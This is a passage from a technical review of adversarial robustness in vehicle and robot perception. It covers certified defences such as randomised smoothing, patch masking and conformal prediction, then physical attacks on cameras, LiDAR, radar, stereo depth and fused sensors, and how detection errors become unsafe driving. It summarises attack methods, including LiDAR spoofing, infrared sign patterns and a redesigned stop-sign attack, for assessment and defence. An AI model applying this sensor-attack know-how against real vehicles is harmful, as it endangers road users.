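Verifiers can also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one answer from α,β-CROWN that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from the fourth-placed NeuralSAT. On the vision transformers, the tenth-placed tool reported proofs in all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier, because they filtered out most of the images with adversarial examples. Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs in a product. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that computer arithmetic can make a deployed network behave differently from the ideal one that verifiers analyse. Every verifier they tested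 failed at least one test.

### Camera movement and other changes to the scene

Most of these proofs assume a limit on how far each pixel value can change, but a robot's view also changes when the camera moves. The indoor benchmark in the table accounts for this by using a dense 3D map of a room to compute the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during a small camera movement. The verifier must then show that the label stays the same for all values within these ranges.

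The movements are extremely small, for example 0.00001 metres along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A robot travelling at one metre per second moves 0.00001 metres in ten microseconds, so the 93 proofs cover much less movement than takes place between two frames of video.

Some designers put a generative network, which turns a few numbers into an image, in front of the model they want to verify. The verifier then has to consider ranges for those numbers instead of for thousands of pixels. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator slants handwritten digits, and α,β-CROWN proved 64 of 72 cases and refuted the other eight. In another, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. Each case required the steering output to stay close to a simple linear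 model, and α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60.

These proofs cover larger and more natural changes to images, but only those that the generator can produce. For example, if the generator can't produce glare on the runway, the proof doesn't cover glare.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs, whereas bound propagation has to follow the calculation through every layer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that randomised smoothing works with almost any architecture or training routine. The method makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label the model gives most often.

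Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives that label. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image overlap heavily with those of the old one, so the vote cannot change much. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the limit on the change depends only on p and the size of the shift, whatever the model. After a shift of Euclidean length r, the probability of the same label is still at least

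Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label is certain to win the vote while this value is above one half. Since Φ(0) = 1/2, that holds for every shift shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The resulting guarantee has a small, stated probability of being wrong. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the standard procedure uses up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, which takes more than 1,500 GPU hours for 50,000 images. A car that did this for 30 frames a second would need three million classifications per second. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is above about 0.99993, which limits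 R to about 0.95 when σ is 0.25.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the images harder to recognise, so developers train the model on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several versions on CIFAR-10 using the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of all pixel changes. Without noisy training, certified accuracy was roughly at the level of guessing among ten classes. With noisy training, the best standard method certified 69.8% of the images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. The paper's own method reaches 81.0% at a radius of 3, but it replaces much of the sampling with an approximation of the network, so its guarantee depends on how good that approximation is.

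A radius of 0.58 is also very small for a camera image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If the attacker spreads a change of 0.58 evenly over all of them, each value moves by about 0.0015, less than half of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 exceeds the radius.

A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of the image and contains 7,500 values. If each value changes by 1, the image moves a distance of √7,500, or about 87, which is about 150 times the certified radius. A guarantee of this size is therefore almost irrelevant to stickers.

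### Proofs against patches

A proof of robustness to stickers needs a different limit on the attacker, one that restricts the area they can change but allows any change within it. PatchCleanser, a defence published in 2022, provides such a proof for image classifiers by covering parts of the image with a set of square masks. The masks are arranged so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

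The system classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If some differ from the majority, the system goes back to each mask that produced a minority answer and classifies the image again with every other mask added, one at a time. If a minority answer stays the same under all the second masks, the system returns it. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

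To certify an image, a tester checks that the model labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. If it does and an attacker then adds a patch, one of the masks will hide the patch. The answer under that mask is correct and stays correct whichever second mask the system adds. An incorrect answer under any other mask changes when the system adds the mask that hides the patch, so it cannot pass the second round. The system therefore returns the correct label even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

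*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy, and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The defence did worse on traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied it to 2,000 German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. They used 36 masks, so each image had to pass 666 checks. An ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier labelled 99.2% of the clean signs correctly, but only 4.8% of the signs passed every check.

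The masks caused the problem, because one mask near the centre of a speed limit sign can hide the digits and make signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. In a smaller network that Saxena and colleagues examined, a mask at the border led to an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks led to a rate of 50 to 59%. That network had no certified speed limit signs.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the models on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 1.7% to 53.5% for the smaller network. The defended ResNet-50 labelled 93.7% of clean signs correctly, down from 96.1% before the change in training.

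They also attacked the signs with digital patches, and the defended ResNet-50 still labelled 85.7% correctly. But they made the patches to fool the undefended model, so an adaptive attack could lower that accuracy. The 60.0% would hold against any attack within the budget.

That budget allows one square patch small enough to fit inside a mask. If a sign 60 centimetres across fills the image, the largest permitted patch is about 9 centimetres square. The proof does not cover one long strip or multiple stickers in different places, such as those on the stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues altered. The proof also assumes that another component has already found the sign and cropped the image correctly.

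Later work has tried to relax some of these limits. *CertMask* (2025) redesigns the set of masks and considers patches of up to 3% of an ImageNet image. The usual check requires a clean image and its true label, which are available in testing but not to a vehicle on the road, where the sign ahead may already carry a patch. *MRCert* (2026) therefore aims to certify images that may already contain a patch.

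### Conformal prediction

The methods above try to guarantee one label. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set includes the true one. A car that received the set "stop sign or yield sign" could slow down without knowing which is correct. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) states the guarantee as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is a new input, Y its true label, C(X) the set, and α the error rate that the user accepts.

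The usual version works with any trained model and a separate group of labelled images for calibration. Suppose there are 999 of these images and the user wants 90% coverage. The tester scores each image as one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label, then sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if the model gives a road sign probabilities of 60% for stop, 25% for yield and 10% for speed limit, the set is "stop, yield".

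The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration images and the new image were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new image's true label is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, however bad the model is. The 90% figure is an average over all images, so coverage could be well above 90% by day and well below it at night.

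An attacker breaks the assumption by altering the new image after calibration. Suppose the model gives "stop" a probability of 20% on a clean image, which is high enough for the set to include it. If the attacker lowers the probability to 12%, "stop" drops out of the set. The attacker can try to do this for every image, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by making the sets larger. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes the general approach, which is to prove how far an attacker can move a score within the budget and then allow for the worst case. If no permitted change can move a score by more than 0.1, the threshold in the example rises from 0.85 to 0.95, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.05. The label "stop", which has a probability of 12% after the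 attack, therefore stays in the set. As *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains, the robust set for the attacked image always contains the ordinary set for the clean image, so coverage cannot fall below 90%. The drawback is that the first sign now gets all three labels.

Many robust methods need a lot of computation because they use randomised smoothing to bound the score. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) report that earlier methods needed around 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Their method uses about 150 on CIFAR-10 and produces smaller prediction sets. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* needs only one copy, but its guarantee is an average over the random noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed.

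Another option is to calibrate on images that the tester has already attacked. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives conditions under which this keeps coverage within a chosen tolerance. The result depends on how strong the calibration attack is compared with the real one, so the tester has to assume something about the attacker's effort as well as the budget.

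Coverage alone is a poor measure of how useful the sets are. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), models trained in different ways all had coverage of roughly 89 to 91% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. Some models' sets averaged only 8 or 9 labels, while one model's averaged about 74 of the 100 available. A car can do very little with a list of 74 possible objects, and a robust method would have to enlarge these sets further. An assessor should therefore ask for the average set size under the stated budget along with the coverage.

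### Does a proof make the system safe?

Cullen and colleagues argue that a robustness proof may give users a false sense of security. Proving local robustness shows that the label will not change near a given input, but not that the label is right. They give the example of a classifier that ignores the image and returns the same label with a probability of 0.75. Randomised smoothing would certify it for every input, with a radius of about 0.17 when σ is 0.25.

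The same is true of an image that somebody has already attacked. Suppose a sticker makes a smoothed classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign in 99% of the noisy copies. The image gets the same radius of 0.58 as a correctly labelled one, and the proof shows that small changes will not restore the correct label. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the radius can narrow the search for adversarial examples by ruling out changes smaller than the radius.

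This criticism applies mainly to proofs computed while a system is running. In a test, the assessor knows the true labels, and certified accuracy counts only images that the model labels correctly. The classifier that ignores the image would score about 10% on a test with ten equally common classes. On the road, the car has no true label to check against, so a large radius doesn't show that it has read a sign correctly.

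Cullen and colleagues also point out that the usual budgets are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the image. A slight camera tilt can produce an image of a sign that is far from the original in Euclidean distance, even though a person sees the same sign. The proof remains valid, but it does not apply to the new image.

Mangal and colleagues accept that the practical effect of this research is unclear and that attackers do not have to keep their changes within a norm bound, but they argue that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. They also argue that proofs end the cycle in which stronger attacks defeat each new defence, because, unlike a proof, a score based on attacks depends on which attacks existed at the time of the test.

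The robust accuracy of the dummy-output defence roughly halved when Yu and colleagues changed the attack. By contrast, no future attack within the same budget can reduce the 35.49% certified accuracy from VNN-COMP, provided that the verifier is sound and the deployed network behaves like the one it analysed. A modest certified accuracy may therefore be more useful to an assessor than a higher measured accuracy that a new attack could lower.

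That advantage depends on defining what the attacker may do. This can be done for a square patch covering 2.4% of an image, but nobody has a formula for every picture that a person would still recognise as a pedestrian. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe a framework from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry, that includes both proofs and tests with altered inputs. They warn that formal proof may be infeasible when a model is too complex or lacks a formal specification, and the procedure they set out in detail relies on testing.

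## Physical attacks on cameras, LiDAR and combined sensors

A physical attacker changes the scene or the signal entering a sensor rather than setting pixel values directly, and the sensor alters the result before the perception model receives it. This makes physical attacks harder to carry out and test than edits to an image file. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025 and found that only 15 included real-world tests. The targets were cameras in 17 studies, LiDAR in 17, radar in seven and systems that combine sensors in seven.

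### Why printed patterns often fail

The more refined attack by Kurakin and colleagues lost most of its effect when they printed the images and photographed them. Such an attack relies on precise pixel values, which printing and photographing usually change.

A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records a sign 60 centimetres wide as 60 pixels across at 10 metres but only 20 at 30 metres, so the finer parts of a pattern blur together with distance. A flat sign also appears half as wide when seen from 60 degrees to the side. Sun, shadow and headlights change its colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour in a file. The camera then adjusts the exposure, reduces noise and often compresses the image.

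Attackers respond by designing the pattern for many views at once. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, credit a method called expectation over transformation with laying the foundation for physical adversarial examples. The attacker simulates a range of viewing conditions T, such as different sizes, tilts and brightness levels, and looks for a pattern δ that will

maximise the average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) over conditions t drawn from T.

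A detail that works in only one view adds little to this average, so the search favours features that work in most views. The average covers only simulated conditions, and an attack with a high average can still fail completely at some distances. When a physical attack fails, an assessor should ask whether its designers prepared it for the conditions of the trial. If they did not, its failure is weak evidence that the model is robust.

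Averaging cannot help when the pattern is out of the camera's view. Zheng and colleagues (2024) noted in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* that flat patches have limited effect across varied angles and distances, so they designed a texture that covers a vehicle's whole surface. They used it to attack a model that estimates distance from a single camera. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to systems with two cameras.

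### Patterns on signs, clothing and roads

The oldest type of physical attack exploits the fact that a camera records only the light that reaches it, so a detector has to infer from colour and shape whether an object is a sign, a person or a car. Examples include the 2017 stop sign stickers and a 2020 attack, covered in the survey by Li and colleagues, that used patterned T-shirts. Clothing is harder for an attacker to use than a sign because it folds as the wearer moves.

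Shuvo and Hossain stretched a picture of a car across the road surface so that, like pavement art, it looks three-dimensional from one viewpoint. They chose its dimensions using one detector and tested it on four others in CARLA, a driving simulator, taking 25 measurements for each metre of the approach. At 20 to 50 miles per hour, the detectors began to report a car when they were within 10 metres of the picture, and the success rate reached 100% before 7 metres. Between 3 and 9 metres, success averaged about 71% in sunny or cloudy weather, 63% at night and 56% in rain.

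The breakdown by distance and weather is useful, but nobody painted the picture on a real road. In the 2026 road trial described earlier, a printed stop sign fooled the object detector during only part of the approach, which is physical evidence that success depends on distance.

### Projected and infrared light

A camera also cannot distinguish a bright shape painted on a sign from one projected onto it. Shuvo and Hossain note that an earlier projector attack worked only at night. More recent work uses near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many camera sensors can detect.

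*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested infrared patterns on traffic signs from several camera positions and from a moving car. The car approached from 30 metres at 10 and 30 km/h, and the outdoor success rates ranged from 80% to 100%. The success rate fell at one of the more distant positions, where the steeper angle made the reflection less visible. The paper also reports that nine of ten patterns transferred successfully in one scenario. The 95% confidence interval for this success rate is about 60% to 98%.

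*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) made the infrared pattern changeable by using a display that an attacker can trigger remotely. It reports high success rates in trials covering two signs, 12 models, distances up to 20 metres and several light levels. It proposes a filter that blocks near-infrared light as one defence. Khan and colleagues point out that automotive cameras already have filters that block wavelengths above roughly 700 nanometres, so an attacker would need a far more powerful source to get through them. An infrared result therefore applies to a particular vehicle only if the test camera had a filter similar to that vehicle's.

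### False LiDAR returns

A LiDAR calculates distance as ct/2, where t is the time a laser pulse takes to return and c is the speed of light. An error of 100 nanoseconds in t moves a point by 15 metres. The sensor detects light of a certain wavelength that arrives within a certain time, and an attacker can send such light with a laser. The attacker can inject points where nothing exists or overwrite the reflections from a real object so that it disappears.

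For years, the main reason to doubt the threat from LiDAR spoofing was that it had worked only in slow, short-range trials. A table of earlier work in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists no physical trial with a car approaching faster than 5 km/h or a range above 15 metres.

Sato and colleagues built a roadside system that locates a car's LiDAR with an infrared camera and keeps a laser aimed at it. They attacked a car driving at up to 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. Their removal attack had a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance at 60 km/h. They also injected at least 1,000 false points into the LiDAR scan from a car driving at 60 km/h.

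Newer LiDARs have features that make such attacks harder. Some randomise their pulse timing, which defeats attacks that need to predict the scan. Others use pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether a returning pulse matches one the sensor sent. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop LiDARs interfering with each other, but it also greatly weakened the basic removal attack. Sato and colleagues then designed an adaptive version that uses partial knowledge of the scan timing. On three commercial LiDARs, it removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Against a moving car, it succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away.

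These results largely answer the objection about speed and range, although the threat model assumes a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height. The drive from 110 to 20 metres takes only 5.4 seconds at 60 km/h, and a LiDAR that scans ten times a second would produce about 54 scans. A percentage calculated over scans can therefore come from very few drives. Sato and colleagues also tested the removal attack on a vehicle running self-driving software, but only at 5 km/h.

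The follow-up by Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), *From Lab to Road*, adds ways to detect the attack. Many robots also use LiDAR to work out their own position, by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable this matching is to false points, and uses that score to guide an attack on a real robot's position estimate during a long drive.

### Radar

A car radar sends out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, then compares it with the echo. The longer the echo takes to return, the more the outgoing frequency has risen, so the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. An attacker can transmit a false echo or place an object in the scene that reflects radio waves in a misleading way.

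The main physical trials of attacks on radar date from 2023 and 2024. In their survey, Khan and colleagues describe TileMask, which uses objects wrapped in metal foil, and MetaWave, which uses tags made of metamaterial (a material engineered to reflect waves in unusual ways). A third attack, MadRadar, transmits signals that can make a real vehicle vanish from the radar's output. Khan and colleagues report real-world tests of all three but conclude that radar remains underexplored, even though vehicles rely on it in bad weather.

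### Repeated stripes and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. To find the distance to a point, the system locates that point in both images and measures the horizontal shift between them, known as the disparity. If F is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the disparity, the distance to the point is

Z = F · B / d.

Repeated patterns make it hard to find the right match. Suppose the lenses are 0.3 metres apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and a car is 10 metres ahead. The correct disparity is 30 pixels. Vertical stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres across the back of the car repeat every 10 pixels in the image. Matching a stripe to one of its neighbours in the other image gives a disparity of 40 or 20 pixels, which puts the car at 7.5 or 15 metres.

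As the cameras approach a flat pattern facing them, the stripe spacing in the image and the disparity grow in the same proportion, so this mismatch always makes the car seem 25% nearer or 50% farther away. The pattern can therefore cause this error over a wide range of distances, as long as the cameras can still distinguish the stripes.

Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori (2024) showed in *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance* that illusion images could mislead a commercial stereo camera. Using a simulator, they showed that a drone could hit an obstacle as a result. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeated textures that worked well in image files performed poorly as physical patches, but that adding regular gaps between the textures made the attack much more effective.

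*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched for disruptive types of pattern instead of adjusting individual pixels. On recorded driving data, its patches were more effective than pixel-level attacks and transferred much better to other models. The patches also withstood variations in physical conditions in tests in a simulator and on a vehicle with industrial-grade stereo cameras.

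*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a study for the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026 that looked for a common cause of these failures. Sara Rampazzi led the work in collaboration with two Japanese universities. The team tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found the same weakness in all of them. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Even a small pattern could be enough if it was in the right place.

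Rampazzi stresses that the same error can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects also form repeating patterns. An ordinary safety test could therefore find the weakness if it included enough fences, whereas random changes almost never reproduce the pixel-level attacks that Szegedy and colleagues studied. Fixing the weakness would help against both accidents and attacks.

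The team also tried to repair the cause instead of training the models on more examples of troublesome patterns. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to recognise repetition and avoid choosing the wrong match. For AI systems, they modified the models to respond differently to repeated patterns. They tested the repairs in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site. The university's announcement gives no error rates from before or after the repair, so it is better evidence for the explanation of the fault than for how often the fault occurs or how much the repair helps.

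### Combining sensors

Many vehicles combine data from several sensors, a process called sensor fusion. This should help because darkness and glare affect a camera but not a radar, and a camera can read signs that a radar cannot. If one attack fools the camera in 20% of encounters, and a separate attack independently fools the LiDAR in 20%, both sensors fail together in only 4% of encounters. An object designed to fool both at once removes that independence and could raise the figure to as much as 20%.

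The benefit of combining sensors also depends on how the system resolves disagreements between them. If it reports an obstacle whenever either sensor detects one, an attacker must fool both to hide a real obstacle but only one to create a phantom obstacle. If it requires both sensors to agree, phantoms become harder to create and real obstacles become easier to hide. In a learned fusion model, training determines the balance between these two risks.

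In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this balance in five models that combine a camera with radar. They corrupted one sensor at a time in recorded driving data. They blurred or distorted the front camera's images, and removed radar points, added false ones or changed their distances. The table shows results for four of the models at some of the strongest settings.

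| Model and measure | Front camera blurred | 70% of radar points removed | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, detection (mAP) | 47.3% → 35.3% | 57.5% → 55.9% | 57.5% → 53.0% |
| RADIANT, detection (mAP) | 36.3% → 27.2% | 38.0% → 37.0% | 38.0% → 36.5% |
| Cam&mmWave, average depth error | 2.04 m → 10.53 m | 2.04 m → 2.09 m | 2.04 m → 2.31 m |
| DORN, average depth error | 2.38 m → 4.68 m | 2.26 m → 2.31 m | 2.26 m → 2.64 m |

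Some starting scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the changes in score are comparable. Blurring the camera images lowered scores far more than corrupting the radar data did. Zhou and colleagues explain that the detectors usually propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match those proposals. This filters out many false radar points, but it also means that the detectors cannot easily use radar to find an object the camera has missed. The models appear robust to radar attacks partly because they make little use of the radar.

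All of these attacks were simulated, and none was optimized to cause the most damage, so a carefully designed radar attack might do more harm. The averages may also understate the harm from camera blur, because only the front camera was blurred and the car that made the recordings had six.

Researchers have also tried to defeat several sensors with a single attack. Li and colleagues describe three examples. The first, from 2021, is a 3D-printed object designed to escape detection by both camera and LiDAR. The second is the "frustum attack" of 2022, tested on eight perception algorithms. A camera gives an object's direction more reliably than its distance, so false LiDAR points placed along the line of sight to a real object can agree with the image while putting the object at the wrong distance. According to a table by Sato and colleagues, the physical part of that work took place within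 5 metres of a stationary LiDAR. The third, from 2024, is a single object that interferes with camera, LiDAR and radar together. Khan and colleagues record both simulated and real-world tests of it.

Khan and colleagues also built their own combined attack, entirely on recorded data. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image and added a matching cluster of LiDAR points. The system reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene. They present only one example and acknowledge that they assumed the attacker could produce both signals perfectly. In their background section, they describe the detector they used, PointPillars, as an algorithm for LiDAR data. The result may therefore show only that well-placed false points can fool a LiDAR detector, which earlier studies had established.

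There is fairly little physical evidence that attacks can defeat sensor fusion, and the evidence that fusion stops attacks is also thin. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies attacked fused systems, and they cite just four that coordinated an attack across sensors. Sixteen studies proposed defences based on multiple sensors, often without testing whether fusion would stop the attack being studied. An assessor should not treat a vehicle as more robust for having three kinds of sensor until someone has tested the combination against attacks.

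### How to report a physical test

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different measures. Eykholt and colleagues counted video frames in which the classifier gave the label they had chosen. Shuvo and Hossain counted frames in which the detector was wrong with more than 80% confidence. Studies of stereo depth often measure error in metres. The cameras, models, distances and lighting also differ.

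The definition of a successful attack can even change which model looks safest. In Shuvo and Hossain's tests, the attack averaged 71% success against the detector Faster R-CNN but only 27% against RetinaNet. They attribute the low figure to RetinaNet's weaker baseline, which was 65 to 75% compared with 85 to 95% for the other detectors. A success required more than 80% confidence, so a detector that is rarely that confident will look robust even if it is wrong just as often.

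A useful report gives the success rate separately for each range of distance, angle and light, along with the number of passes (complete approaches to the object) and a confidence interval. Neighbouring frames from the same pass are nearly identical, so 150 frames from one pass provide much less information than 150 passes. For example, a team could make 20 passes in daylight, driving straight towards a sign, and record whether the attack succeeds in each distance range.

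| Distance | Successful passes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| 10–20 m | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| 20–30 m | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3–30% |

The most important result is that the attack works mainly at close range, which a single average of 55% would hide. Whether the attack is dangerous at that range depends on the car's speed and on what it detected earlier. The team should also drive the same route with an unaltered sign, because detectors miss some distant signs even without an attack. It should repeat the drive with a random pattern of the same size on the sign, to measure how much of the effect comes from covering part of the sign.

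By the same arithmetic, if an attack fails in all 20 passes, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends to about 16%. That interval applies only to the pattern and conditions the team tested.

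## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre in driving systems

An attack that hides a stop sign only at close range may come too late to matter, because the car may already have seen the sign and started braking. Checking this requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. Such tests of attacks are uncommon. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that reported how the whole vehicle failed when a learned model was attacked.

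### How an error passes through the system

A tracker typically creates a record of an object after the detector finds it in several consecutive frames, and deletes the record after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, deletes a record after six misses, while one research tracker waits for 40. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, a car travels about 4 metres during six misses and 27 metres during 40.

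Suppose an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, independently from one frame to the next. The chance that it hides the sign in a given run of six frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. That chance rises to 53% if the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and to 89% at 98%. Tracking therefore prevents most of the effect of a moderate attack, but very little of the effect of a strong one.

Tracking can also make an error worse. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in recorded driving data. After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's record, including the past movement the system needed to predict the car's path.

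Prediction extends an object's recent movement into the future, so a small error that grows from frame to frame can look like real motion. If a parked car seems to drift sideways by 10 centimetres every tenth of a second, the system may predict that it will move 3 metres in the next three seconds. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) exploits this with a fixed pattern on a vehicle. As the viewing angle changed, the pattern shifted the vehicle's estimated position by up to 0.70 metres. Predicted positions were wrong by about 3 metres on average, and the attack triggered hard braking in up to 66.7% of cases. Some systems dampen such errors. Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement and may skip the prediction if the object is moving too slowly.

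The effect of a wrong detection on planning depends on the scene. A false obstacle directly ahead forces the car to brake, but the same obstacle beside the road may change nothing. Missing a stop sign also does little harm if the car is already stopping behind another vehicle.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. An attack that begins within this distance may be too late to prevent a stop, and if a hidden sign is detected again only within this distance, the car may not be able to stop in time.

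Emergency braking and adaptive cruise control can act as a last safeguard, but they also rely on perception. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined how both respond to false LiDAR objects and found recurring failures that testing perception accuracy alone would not reveal. Simple safeguards in the controllers reduced these failures without changes to perception.

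### Measuring what the vehicle does

| Measure | Definition | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of drives in which the car breaks a stated rule, such as stopping before the line | How far past the line the car went |
| Collision rate | Share of drives with a collision | Speed at impact, and near misses |
| Lane deviation | Distance from the car to the centre of its lane, usually averaged over the drive | A short but dangerous swerve |
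| Time to collision | Distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it | Obstacles that are about to change course |
| Time to intervention | Time from the start of the attack until a person or backup system must take over | Whether a real driver would react in time |

Time to collision can reveal danger even when there is no crash. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied cars that share sensor data and simulated an attacker who made a stopped vehicle appear out of the way. In four of ten runs, the car braked late, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, it was 0.1 seconds while the car was still moving at 22 km/h.

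All of these measures need a comparison with attack-free drives, because simulated cars also wander and make mistakes without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the deviation in a normal drive and counts an attack as successful only if the excess stays above a threshold for several consecutive steps. This excludes momentary wobbles but still catches failures that an average over the whole drive would dilute.

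### Why hidden stop signs did not cause violations

Wang and colleagues were the first to compare systematically how often attacks on stop signs succeed in individual frames with how often they cause violations. They printed signs carrying three published patterns (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 to 4 metres away. For each distance range, they measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign. They then ran a car in the SVL simulator and randomly deleted its stop sign detections at those rates. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo, and braking control from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system.

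The patterns hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames, averaged over distance, yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs per combination at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car always had a record of the sign by the time it needed to brake. With the SIB pattern, for example, one detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the braking point for 30 mph.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the pattern's effect, because it averages nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector did not find an ordinary sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The pattern reduced detection only within 10 metres, where a car travelling at 25 mph should already be braking.

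Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, an attack for the whole system. They concentrated on the distances between the point where the detector normally starts to find the sign and the last point where the car can still stop. They also gave more weight to small sign sizes, because the sign looks small for most of the approach. The table shows results at speeds where the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

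| Pattern and detector | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, critical distances | Violations after redesign (originally 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

On average, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. The redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 less often than the original RP2 pattern hid it from YOLOv2, but it caused far more violations because it succeeded at the right distances.

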